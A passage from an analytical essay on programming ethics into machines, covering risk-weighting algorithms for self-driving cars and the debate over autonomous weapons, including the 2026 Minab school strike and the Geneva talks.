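C is hard to defend because it exposes both the passenger and the cyclist to more risk than either A or B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. If equality matters in itself, there is some reason to make people worse off until they are level, even when nobody gains. In Geisslinger's more extreme example, someone who considered only equality would choose certain harm of the greatest possible severity to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them.

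The case for A depends on what the harm score means. If it measures how bad an injury would be, a cautious person might accept a 10 per cent chance of a broken wrist to avoid a 2 per cent chance of death. But the Munich score is the probability of a serious injury if there is a collision. The cyclist then has a 4 per cent chance of a serious injury under A and a 1.8 per cent chance under B, so B would be better for the cyclist. The worst-harm rule relies heavily on Geisslinger's assumption that the score also tracks how severe the injuries are, which may be true.

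Because each principle can give strange results alone, the planner combines them:

cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference + w_M × (worst harm)^γ

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle matters. The worst-harm term leaves out the probability of a collision, which is usually small, so it would dominate the other terms if the exponent γ didn't shrink it. With all three weights at 1 and γ at 10, A scores 0.050, B scores 0.371 and C scores 0.051, so the car takes A, which has the lowest score. With γ at 40, B's score falls to 0.037 and the car takes B. Geisslinger describes γ as an empirical factor for bringing the terms into a similar range, but in this example changing it also changes which risks the passenger and cyclist face.

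Combining the principles doesn't remove the levelling-down problem either. Suppose there are n road users, and the safest one's risk rises by a small amount d while nothing else changes. The average risk rises by d/n, but the average difference falls by 2d/n because that person's risk is now closer to everyone else's. The overall cost therefore falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. The Munich team used equal weights in its simulations, so making the safest person less safe lowered the cost. This may seldom affect the car's choice, since few manoeuvres change only one person's risk. Engineers could prevent it by discarding any trajectory that is worse for somebody and better for nobody, which would eliminate C before the planner compared costs.

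Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a later summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argued that the Munich team had taken some of the principles out of context, and that the principles could directly oppose each other. The three trajectories illustrate the second point. Geisslinger reasonably treats such conflicts as the reason for using several principles, but the weights in a weighted sum then need to be justified.

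The Munich team thought the weights should come from a social consensus and did not propose final ones. Geisslinger built an online survey to estimate them. Each participant chooses nine times between two ways of dividing risk between two people. The questions don't mention traffic, so participants cannot favour a cyclist over a passenger or blame either one. The survey lets the public set the weights of the three principles, which the researchers chose.

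### Fault and the limit on risk

The planner can also give less weight to risks faced by people who are responsible for the danger. It assigns each road user a number r, at least 0 and less than 1, and subtracts that share of the person's risk from the average-risk term. If a cyclist has run a red light and r is 0.5, the cyclist's risk counts half as much in that term but still counts fully in the other two.

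The software assigns responsibility partly by calculating the area that each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside the cyclist's area, the cyclist would be responsible for it. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small r, because heavy, fast vehicles create more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues hoped that this part of the design would also discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars, assuming the cars will stop. They did not settle how large r should be for each offence, and accepted that the software could not distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

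Geisslinger's version divides the discount by the number of road users, as the average-risk term does, but the formula in the 2022 paper lacks this division. Taken literally, with two road users and an r of 0.6, the 2022 formula would subtract more for the guilty person's risk than the average-risk term had added. Together, the discount and the average-risk term would then reward the car for endangering that person further, a kind of punishment Geisslinger explicitly wanted to rule out.

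None of these terms reflects the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If two trajectories create the same risks for the same people, they get the same risk cost, even if the car steers towards someone in one and fails to avoid someone in the other. The German commission's rules and Chris Gerdes's duty of care, by contrast, would protect an uninvolved pedestrian on the pavement. In the Munich planner, the pedestrian's innocence only means that their risk isn't discounted, and a large enough benefit to others could outweigh that risk.

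The maximum acceptable risk, by contrast, is a limit that other benefits cannot offset. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car must stay behind as long as that is a valid option. Below the limit, the planner weighs risk against speed and comfort, so it may accept slightly more danger to save time. If every option exceeds the limit, the planner considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues did not set the limit, but they suggested the current level of safety with human drivers as a possible starting point. The limit and the weight given to delay would affect every overtaking manoeuvre, so they may matter more to cyclists than any rule for unavoidable crashes.

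### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the Munich planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar with the Munich and selfish planners. The risk to others was significantly lower with the Munich planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, and their gain was larger than the car's loss.

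*Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by the Munich institute IEAI, highlights the higher risk to cyclists under the selfish algorithm. This is accurate, but the researchers measured risk with the same formulas that their planner was designed to minimise, so it was likely to score better. Injuries in the simulated crashes are a more independent test. They mostly confirmed the risk results, but the total harm to road users outside the car was similar with the Munich and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues blamed this on inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

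The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility term out of the test. The results therefore do not measure how well that term works.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticized the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's perspective, without accounting for what other people know about the car. A car passing through another driver's blind spot may have a precise estimate of the gap between them, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. The planner's harm formula does give a cyclist and a car different scores, so their claim that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side is not quite right.

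Their own planner estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. They ran it in 683 scenarios, minimising either the car's risk, everyone else's risk or both together. At one junction, the car turned left before another vehicle arrived when the planner minimised only the car's risk, but stopped and let the vehicle pass in the other two versions. Minimising only everyone else's risk gave the worst overall result, because the car took on so much risk. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising both increased the car's risk by 7 to 9 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent.

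Some of that reduction may come from making the car more predictable rather than from preventing injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are at an early stage. Counting other people's uncertainty at all is a moral decision. It means a cyclist has some claim not to be overtaken without warning, even if the car's own sensors show that the gap is safe.

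### Protecting whoever is worst off

The philosopher Derek Leben, who later served as one of the examiners of Geisslinger's dissertation, based a whole algorithm on Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He argued that they would choose the rules that make the worst position as good as possible, a principle called maximin. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben defends using such a principle by arguing that morality exists to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested beings, and that engineers should work on that problem directly rather than copy human moral psychology.

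*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes in its lane, each pedestrian has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and the passenger has a 99 per cent chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 per cent chance and each pedestrian has a 99 per cent chance. The algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival under each action, which is 5 per cent for braking and 1 per cent for swerving, and picks the action where that figure is higher. The car therefore brakes and hits the pedestrians. On average, 3.8 people die, compared with 1.0 if it swerves.

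The veil of ignorance does not obviously support this. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79 per cent chance if it swerves. The ex ante argument for saving the greater number starts from the same ignorance but reaches the opposite rule, because it lets people use the probability of ending up in each position, while under maximin they consider only the worst one. Leben replies that maximin seems less strange to people who really imagine that they could be anyone, and that any rule a machine follows consistently will sometimes give counterintuitive results. The second point is true, but it doesn't help to choose between rules.

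The algorithm is also very sensitive to small errors. If the passenger had a 5 per cent chance of surviving a crash into the wall and the pedestrians had a 1 per cent chance of surviving being hit, the car would swerve. Who is likely to die would depend on a difference of four percentage points, and no car could estimate the chances of survival that precisely in an emergency.

Even the way the software handles ties can affect whom it saves. Suppose braking would hit four people and swerving would hit one. Anyone hit has a 1 per cent chance of survival, and anyone not hit has a 99 per cent chance. According to the 2017 article, the software should remove the tied outcomes and compare what remains. If it removes all the 1 per cents at once, only 99 per cents remain on both sides, so it chooses at random between hitting one person and hitting four. If it removes them one at a time, the next-worst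 chance is 1 per cent for braking and 99 per cent for swerving, so it swerves and spares the four.

Another objection is that the algorithm rewards people for being fragile, as in Lin's example of the motorcyclist with a helmet. A passenger without a seat belt would be less likely to survive hitting the wall, and so would have a stronger claim to be spared. Leben thought that few people would take off their seat belts for this reason, because such dilemmas are rare and seat belts protect people in many other crashes.

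Leben and the Munich team both appeal to Rawls, but their rules can favour different trajectories. If the harm scores in the three-trajectory example are chances of death, the highest overall risk of dying is 0.040 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.050 for C. Leben's rule compares these risks and selects B, while the Munich team's worst-harm term favours A because it leaves out how likely the collision is.

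### Ranking people or rules in strict order

Other engineers rank road users instead of using weights. Li and Okhrin describe a 2020 design by Wang and colleagues that reduces road users' collision risks in order of priority. A purely strict ranking, which engineers call lexicographic, would work like alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

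A strict ranking can require a large increase in one person's risk for a tiny reduction in another's. Suppose pedestrians rank above passengers. One trajectory gives a pedestrian a risk of 1 in a million and the passenger a risk of 1 in 100. Another gives the pedestrian a risk of 2 in a million and the passenger a risk of 1 in a million. A strict ranking requires the first trajectory, which multiplies the passenger's risk by 10,000 to reduce the pedestrian's risk by 1 in a million. The engineers could treat such small differences as ties, but they would then have to decide how much extra risk to a pedestrian is too small to matter.

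Ranking rules is often easier to defend than ranking people. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) presents a planning method that uses "totally ordered rulebooks", in which every rule has a fixed rank. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues this work. When a car cannot obey all its rules, such a planner breaks the less important ones first. The German commission's rule that people come before property and animals fits well into such a ranking, since few people want a car to accept even a small risk of injuring someone to save its paintwork. A ranking helps much less when both options would break the same rule, for instance by injuring one person or another.

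Setting minimum standards is another way to avoid trading everything off. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a car stuck behind a cyclist on a two-way road. Their software scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants safety and comfort, and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below a threshold, the car has to plan again.

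Suryana and colleagues chose the three perspectives, the thresholds and how quickly each score falls. They used the same constant, 0.2, for every score. If the times are in seconds and the distances in metres, each extra second behind the cyclist reduces the driver's score by the same proportion as each metre over the centre line reduces the policymaker's. They point out that others can adjust these values, but anyone who did so would be deciding how much a driver's impatience should count against the rule to stay in lane.

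### When the car learns to drive

In the Munich planner, an engineer can find the weight for equality and change it. A car that learns to drive from data may have no such setting, because training spreads its behaviour across many adjustable values in a neural network. To give it a rule, engineers can reward behaviour that fits the rule during training, choose or label examples that illustrate it, or add separate software that checks what the network proposes. With the first two methods, they have to test whether the car has learned the rule. The Munich planner also depends partly on learning, because it calculates its explicit costs from a neural network's predictions.

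Li and Okhrin used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Their system, EthicAR, earns rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, but must keep a separate cost below a limit. That cost consists of the Munich team's three terms, weighted equally. The limit applies to the expected total cost over a whole drive, with later costs counting for less, whereas the Munich team's maximum applies to each trajectory. A car could therefore stay within EthicAR's limit while occasionally taking a risk that the Munich maximum would rule out if a safer option existed.

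Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin trained the software more often on experiences from which it still had a lot to learn. They used 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of American streets for training and 75 others for testing. They also trained selfish versions, which counted only the car's own risk, and versions without parts of the training method. The table shows the average risk to other road users under the strictest limit.

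| Training method | Cost based on everyone's risk | Cost based on the car's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| Without the extra practice | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| Without a memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.158 |

A version trained with no risk cost scored 0.398. With the full method, the ethical cost protected other people most. But with either part of the method missing, the car trained to consider everyone was on average more dangerous to others than the selfish one. The results varied so much between scenarios that the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results show that engineers can write a rule into the training and get a car that doesn't follow it well.

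Li and Okhrin also found that considering others could make the car itself safer. With the strictest limit, the car's own risk was 0.029 with the ethical cost and 0.041 with the selfish one. But with the loosest limit, the selfish cost gave the lower risk, at 0.025 against 0.031. In one test, the car was following a cyclist while traffic filled the oncoming lane. The version with no risk cost tried to squeeze past, but EthicAR stayed behind. If staying behind protects everyone, the interests of passengers and cyclists may conflict less in ordinary driving than trolley cases suggest.

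Some of the moral choices in EthicAR are built into its ordinary rewards rather than its ethical cost. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as driving off the road. Li and Okhrin chose these numbers to make training work and probably did not mean that leaving the road is as bad as running someone over, but the software learns from the numbers regardless of their intent.

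### Learning from people's judgments

Engineers could also let people judge examples and have the software work out the rule. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) with 200 written collision scenarios, each described by 40 numbers. Their system is meant to take over from a car's normal driving software only when braking cannot prevent a crash. It then chooses to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

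The researchers first wrote a codebook that gave the "utilitarian" answer to each scenario, which was the action that would hurt the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two people recruited from a college population, with no training in ethics, looked at pairs of responses and picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred, using the formula

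probability of preferring X to Y = 1/(1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

These scores made up 70 per cent of the reward for the driving policy, and fixed safety rules made up the rest. After training, the policy matched the codebook in 42.5 per cent of the 40 test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the policy directly on a reward they had written, its accuracy reached 90.3 per cent.

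Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to saving the most people, and that the system had faithfully learned this preference. However, while the system did swerve right, it never swerved left, which was the codebook's answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for inaction or self-sacrifice would probably not distinguish between left and right, so a fault in training is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers' results also show that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. They acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general.

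The experiment also included a "Kantian" version, for which the correct answer was always to stay on course. This version learned the rule easily, but a program that ignored the road completely would have done just as well, and the researchers treated the result only as a check that the training worked. The rule is also a poor match for Kant's ban on using people. By Thomson's test, a car that swerves into a smaller group does not use them, because it would still have missed the larger group if the smaller one had not been there.

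Calling the codebook utilitarian is also questionable, because it counted injured pedestrians but not injured passengers. A car that followed it would drive its passenger into a wall to spare one pedestrian a minor injury. The researchers, not the two raters, decided whose injuries counted when they wrote the codebook, and the policy that scored 90.3 per cent had learned that definition.

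## A drone strike that endangers a child

Unlike a self-driving car, an armed drone is designed partly to kill people. In the film *Eye in the Sky* (2015), an American drone pilot is about to fire at a house in Nairobi where militants are putting on explosive vests. Then a girl starts selling bread beside the wall. The missile may kill her, but if the pilot holds fire, the bombers may kill as many as 80 people. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys, based on this dilemma, that tested whether people want a machine to decide it as a human would.

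### Launching and cancelling

The surveys had 720, 549 and 556 participants. Each participant read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence (AI) that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would risk a child's life, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Participants judged how much blame the agent deserved for its decision, and in the second and third surveys they also said what it should do.

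More than 80 per cent thought the agent should launch, whether it was the pilot, the drone or the AI. This is a larger majority than Chen and Xie found for switching the mine train, perhaps because the child might survive and the people in the compound were planning a murder, while everyone in the mine was innocent. Thomson's account of trolley cases might suggest a smaller majority for launching, because a missile is a new threat.

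Only 72 per cent of participants who read about the AI, and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone, were comfortable making moral judgments about the machine. The finding that people apply the same norms applies only to these participants. If eight in ten of them favoured launching, they made up about 58 per cent of everyone who read about the AI and 41 per cent of everyone who read about the drone. The others did not necessarily want the machine to hold fire, since someone can think that a strike is right and also that a drone cannot be morally responsible for it.

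Participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, whereas in the mine experiments people blamed the man more for switching the train than for leaving it alone. The pattern differed for the machines, but the evidence on the drone is weaker because the third survey found no significant gap there.

Malle and colleagues explain the difference by the chain of command. A pilot who launches is carrying out a mission for superior officers, which helps to justify the act, while a pilot who cancels has put personal judgment ahead of theirs and needs a different justification. Participants less readily saw the machines as part of a chain of command, so orders counted less in favor of a machine that launched and less against one that cancelled.

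Orders cannot explain the results for the mine train, because the repairman had no commander. Scheutz and Malle later offered an explanation for both cases, that people can imagine being the human but not the machine. They conclude that such machines will have to explain their decisions. People may also be picturing the drone wrongly. A real armed drone is as much a part of a chain of command as its pilot is, because officers authorise its missions and set its limits.

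### What the law of war requires

The main rules on attacks that endanger civilians are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its core principles as binding.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The bombers in the film are lawful targets, and the girl is not. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking, to choose the weapon and the moment that endanger civilians least, and to call off an attack if it proves unlawful. In the film, an agent on the ground tries to buy all the girl's bread so that she will go home.

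These three rules are much like the doctrine of double effect. Nobody may aim at the girl, but the law may permit an attack that the pilot foresees will kill her. Most participants thought the agent should launch the strike, but the law does not require it, and a pilot who cancelled would not break any of the three rules.

Distinction and precaution are hard for software mainly because it has to recognise people and objects correctly. Proportionality would be hard even for software that recognised everything. Suppose an engineer wrote the rule as

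D ≤ k × M

where D is the expected number of civilian deaths, M is the military advantage, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. In the film, officers put the girl's chance of dying at 45 per cent, so D is 0.45. If the bombers have an even chance of killing 80 people, the strike prevents 40 expected deaths. It would pass even under a rule that demanded 80 lives saved for each civilian killed.

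This case is unusually easy because there are lives on both sides. More often the target is something like a bridge or a radar station, and there is no common unit for comparing it with a dead child. A bridge's value also depends on the rest of the campaign, since it is worth far more when enemy tanks are about to cross it than a week later. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. No treaty sets a value for k, and the usual legal test is what a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have decided with the information available.

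Even D can be less objective than it looks. The film's 45 per cent comes from a sergeant whose colonel has pressed him to find an aim point that brings the estimate below 50. Real armed forces also estimate civilian deaths, but they do not decide whether to strike from the estimate alone. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officers needed the defence secretary's approval for a strike that they expected to kill about 30 civilians or more. The threshold determined who had to judge whether the strike was justified.

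A machine could avoid the comparison by following a stricter rule, such as never firing if a civilian might die. That rule would be lawful and fairly easy to write, but it would let the bombers in the film leave the house.

### An ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a way to build the law of war into a weapon in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It is a separate piece of software between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It blocks the attack unless three conditions are met:

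1. The attack breaks none of the prohibitions that engineers have derived from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement.
2. At least one order or rule positively requires the attack.
3. The software can find a weapon, an aim point and a moment of release that would probably destroy the target while keeping civilian harm to an acceptable level.

If an attack would break even one prohibition, it does not go ahead, however much there is to gain. The Munich planner for cars, by contrast, mostly weighs risks against each other.

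Arkin's team tested the idea by simulating a 2006 incident. An American drone had filmed about 190 Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and the army held its fire because they were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack. The case suited the governor because the rule concerned a place, and a computer can compare a position with a map.

The girl at the bread stall is a harder case. The bombers are lawful targets and the mission orders the attack, so whether the governor permits the strike depends on the third condition. The governor could try smaller missiles and other aim points, as the sergeant does in the film. But somebody would have to specify in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. Even if the governor calculated the blast accurately, it would be applying that person's view of proportionality.

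Arkin's main argument for such machines is that soldiers often behave badly. French and Lindsay report that he cites surveys in which military personnel admit to unethical views about obeying the laws of war. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Arkin thinks rage and fear can overwhelm people and even lead them to commit war crimes. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect normal people, even with training, to follow the law amid the horror of battle.

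He also points out that a robot has no life of its own to protect, so its makers can hold it to a stricter rule than a soldier. Suppose that one car in 1,000 approaching a checkpoint carries a bomb, and a detector flags 99 per cent of those cars and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 cars, it will flag 99 with bombs and 999 without, so about ten in every eleven flagged cars are harmless. A soldier who waits to find out whether a flagged car is harmless may die, whereas the army can send a robot to look and risk losing the robot instead.

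The argument is convincing for the checkpoint, as long as nobody else is nearby. Someone who holds the same-rules view could accept it too, because the soldier's greater freedom to fire comes from her right of self-defence, and she would lose that freedom if she were watching from a safe place. The drone pilot in the film is already safe in Nevada, so replacing him with software would remove no danger that might distort his judgment. The lives at risk are those of the girl and the people the bombers may attack. A stricter rule about firing would protect her but put them in more danger.

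Lack of emotion also has drawbacks. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* examines the moral problem of systematic killing with autonomous weapons. It begins with Claude Eatherly, a US pilot who suffered immense guilt over his relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. People have committed many atrocities calmly and by following a procedure, so removing rage would not prevent those. In the film, the drone pilot sees the girl and refuses to fire until somebody has recalculated the risk to her. A machine would stop to recalculate only if its designers had foreseen the need and written a rule requiring it.

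Arkin does not think machines are ready to replace soldiers in general. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on using lethal autonomous weapons until they could protect civilians at least as well as human fighters do.

### Who would answer for the killing

Some critics would object even to a governor that worked perfectly. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argued that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Blaming the programmers would be unfair, because they may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes do things they could not predict. Blaming the commander who sent it would also be unfair, because the commander could not control which targets it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless,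 because it cannot suffer. Since nobody could fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

One reply is that the commander's responsibility depends on what she knew. If tests have shown how the aircraft behaves, she is responsible for its attacks much as she would be for artillery fire. If nobody knows how it will behave, she is responsible for sending it anyway. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller instead argued in 2016 that the crucial question is whether the machine redistributes risk fairly, not whether somebody is to blame for each death. For instance, an army might use robots to spare its own soldiers, provided civilians are in no more danger than before. On this view, governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make the weapons.

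These replies show that a legal system could assign responsibility, but the people held responsible might not feel it. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, participants made morally difficult choices with support from an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. The AI's input influenced their choices, and they took less explicit responsibility with support from either AI. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose, so they did not simply feel detached. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes a related worry that soldiers who can blame their tools when something goes wrong may take less care to prevent it, and may gradually lose the ability to make morally difficult decisions themselves.

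### Whether a human must decide

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, was more concerned with how the decision to kill is made than with who answers for it. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he compared that decision to a legal judgment. We would not let even an accurate device convict people, because justice requires a human being to consider the case. He argued that killing someone is likewise arbitrary unless a person has made a considered decision to do it, and that weighing proportionality takes the same kind of human judgment.

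But a person could exercise that judgment earlier. Suppose an officer studies the house for two days, decides that the bombers are lawful targets, and instructs the drone to cancel if it detects anyone outside. She has considered the case more carefully than a pilot could in the last ten seconds. An article in War on the Rocks argues similarly that a choice has several steps, and that we should ask which to give to algorithms and which to people. Asaro's argument is much stronger against a drone that patrols a province for a week and attacks anyone who fits a description, because no human would have considered the people it killed.

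Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) objected even to a machine that always makes the right decision. They imagined a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country has a just cause for fighting them. He obeys every rule of war, but his killing disturbs us because of his reasons for it. A sociopath who does not hate the enemy but is unmoved by any moral consideration is disturbing too. They thought a machine was like the sociopath, because it might do what the right reasons require but could not act for those reasons. They concluded that, other things being equal, we should prefer a soldier who can.

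This objection is hard to reconcile with the view that Purves and Jenkins later defended with Talbot, that machines are not agents. If a drone is not an agent, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and sent it, just as the reasons that matter for a bullet are those of whoever fired it. Even if the objection succeeds, machines might kill fewer civilians. If conscientious soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 60, few people would accept 40 more deaths so that somebody could act for the right reasons.

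### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but President Trump has not accepted this. DeCamp (2026), in *Trump Still Won’t Admit the US Is Responsible*, quotes him saying in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

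The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November 2026, so the most detailed account of the causes comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their account. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the military area, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. Some intelligence analysts noticed the change, but the main targeting database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility.

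The Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software that Palantir supplies to the US military, then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said some staff trusted these recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment partly to staff cuts.

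Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. That could be true even if Bloomberg's account is right. Software that recommends a site because the database lists it as a military facility may be working as its designers intended, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. But the designers and the military decide whether the software compares old labels with recent images, and whether it warns users that a record is out of date. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

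Maven recommended targets, but Bloomberg did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack, so it was not an autonomous machine in this case. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Minab was not a trolley case either. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the people who approved the strike thought they were attacking a military site, so they did not weigh the children's lives against a military advantage. The failures concerned distinction and precaution. They resemble what happened in Tempe, where Uber's software never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

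Arkin's governor would probably have let the attack go ahead. The school was listed as a military facility, so the attack would have broken no prohibition, the mission would have required it, and the expected civilian harm would have been low. A precautionary condition might have worked better. The software could block an attack on any building that nobody has checked against recent images, or about which two sources disagree. The First Additional Protocol already has a similar rule, which requires attackers to presume that a school is not being used for military purposes if there is doubt.

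O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Arkin has used that case to support his argument about human weakness. The ship's system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending towards them. A machine without that expectation might not have fired. In Minab, the mistake was in the data, so replacing people with software that feels no fear would not have corrected it.

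Speed may have made errors harder to catch. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review each target that meaningful human control is difficult. But the time available was partly a choice. If it takes half an hour to compare a site with recent images, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, so a team with 21 people on duty at all times could do it in a day. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thought the biggest risk was that no one would check the decision afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine made it.

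Governments often describe such deaths as honest mistakes. Talbert and Wolfendale argue in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that this description has unjustifiably excused the people involved in American drone killings. They consider a rule named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944. A court acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly, though wrongly, judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. Applied to Minab, the rule would protect an officer who saw only the database entry. But some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, so it matters whether the officer or whoever designed the process should have made sure this information got through.

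### The American directive and the Geneva talks

The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's 2012 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before use, and developers must test them in realistic conditions. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot, so it mainly governs the designer's choice. A system like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve, would probably not need the senior review, although a mistaken recommendation can be just as deadly.

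No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva that government experts would draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the countries put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

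The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result because it had wanted a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will at least have a draft text, which the Netherlands has led work on since 2024. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) describes growing support for using the draft as a basis for negotiations.

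The countries in Geneva also disagreed about whether machines need separate rules. Russia contended that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, while most of the governments taking part said that law was not designed for automated targeting. Russia is right that an army may not attack civilians, whatever weapon it uses. But under the law, whether an attack is proportionate depends on what a reasonable person in the attacker's position would conclude, and if nobody reviews a particular attack, it is unclear whose judgment a court should examine. The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", so that there is always a person whose judgment a court can examine.

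A treaty's scope would depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon. Jurist cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Under that definition, a treaty would cover a drone that decided by itself whether to fire at the house in Nairobi, but not the system that recommended the school in Minab as a target if a person approved the strike.

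## What would have to be agreed before a rule is programmed

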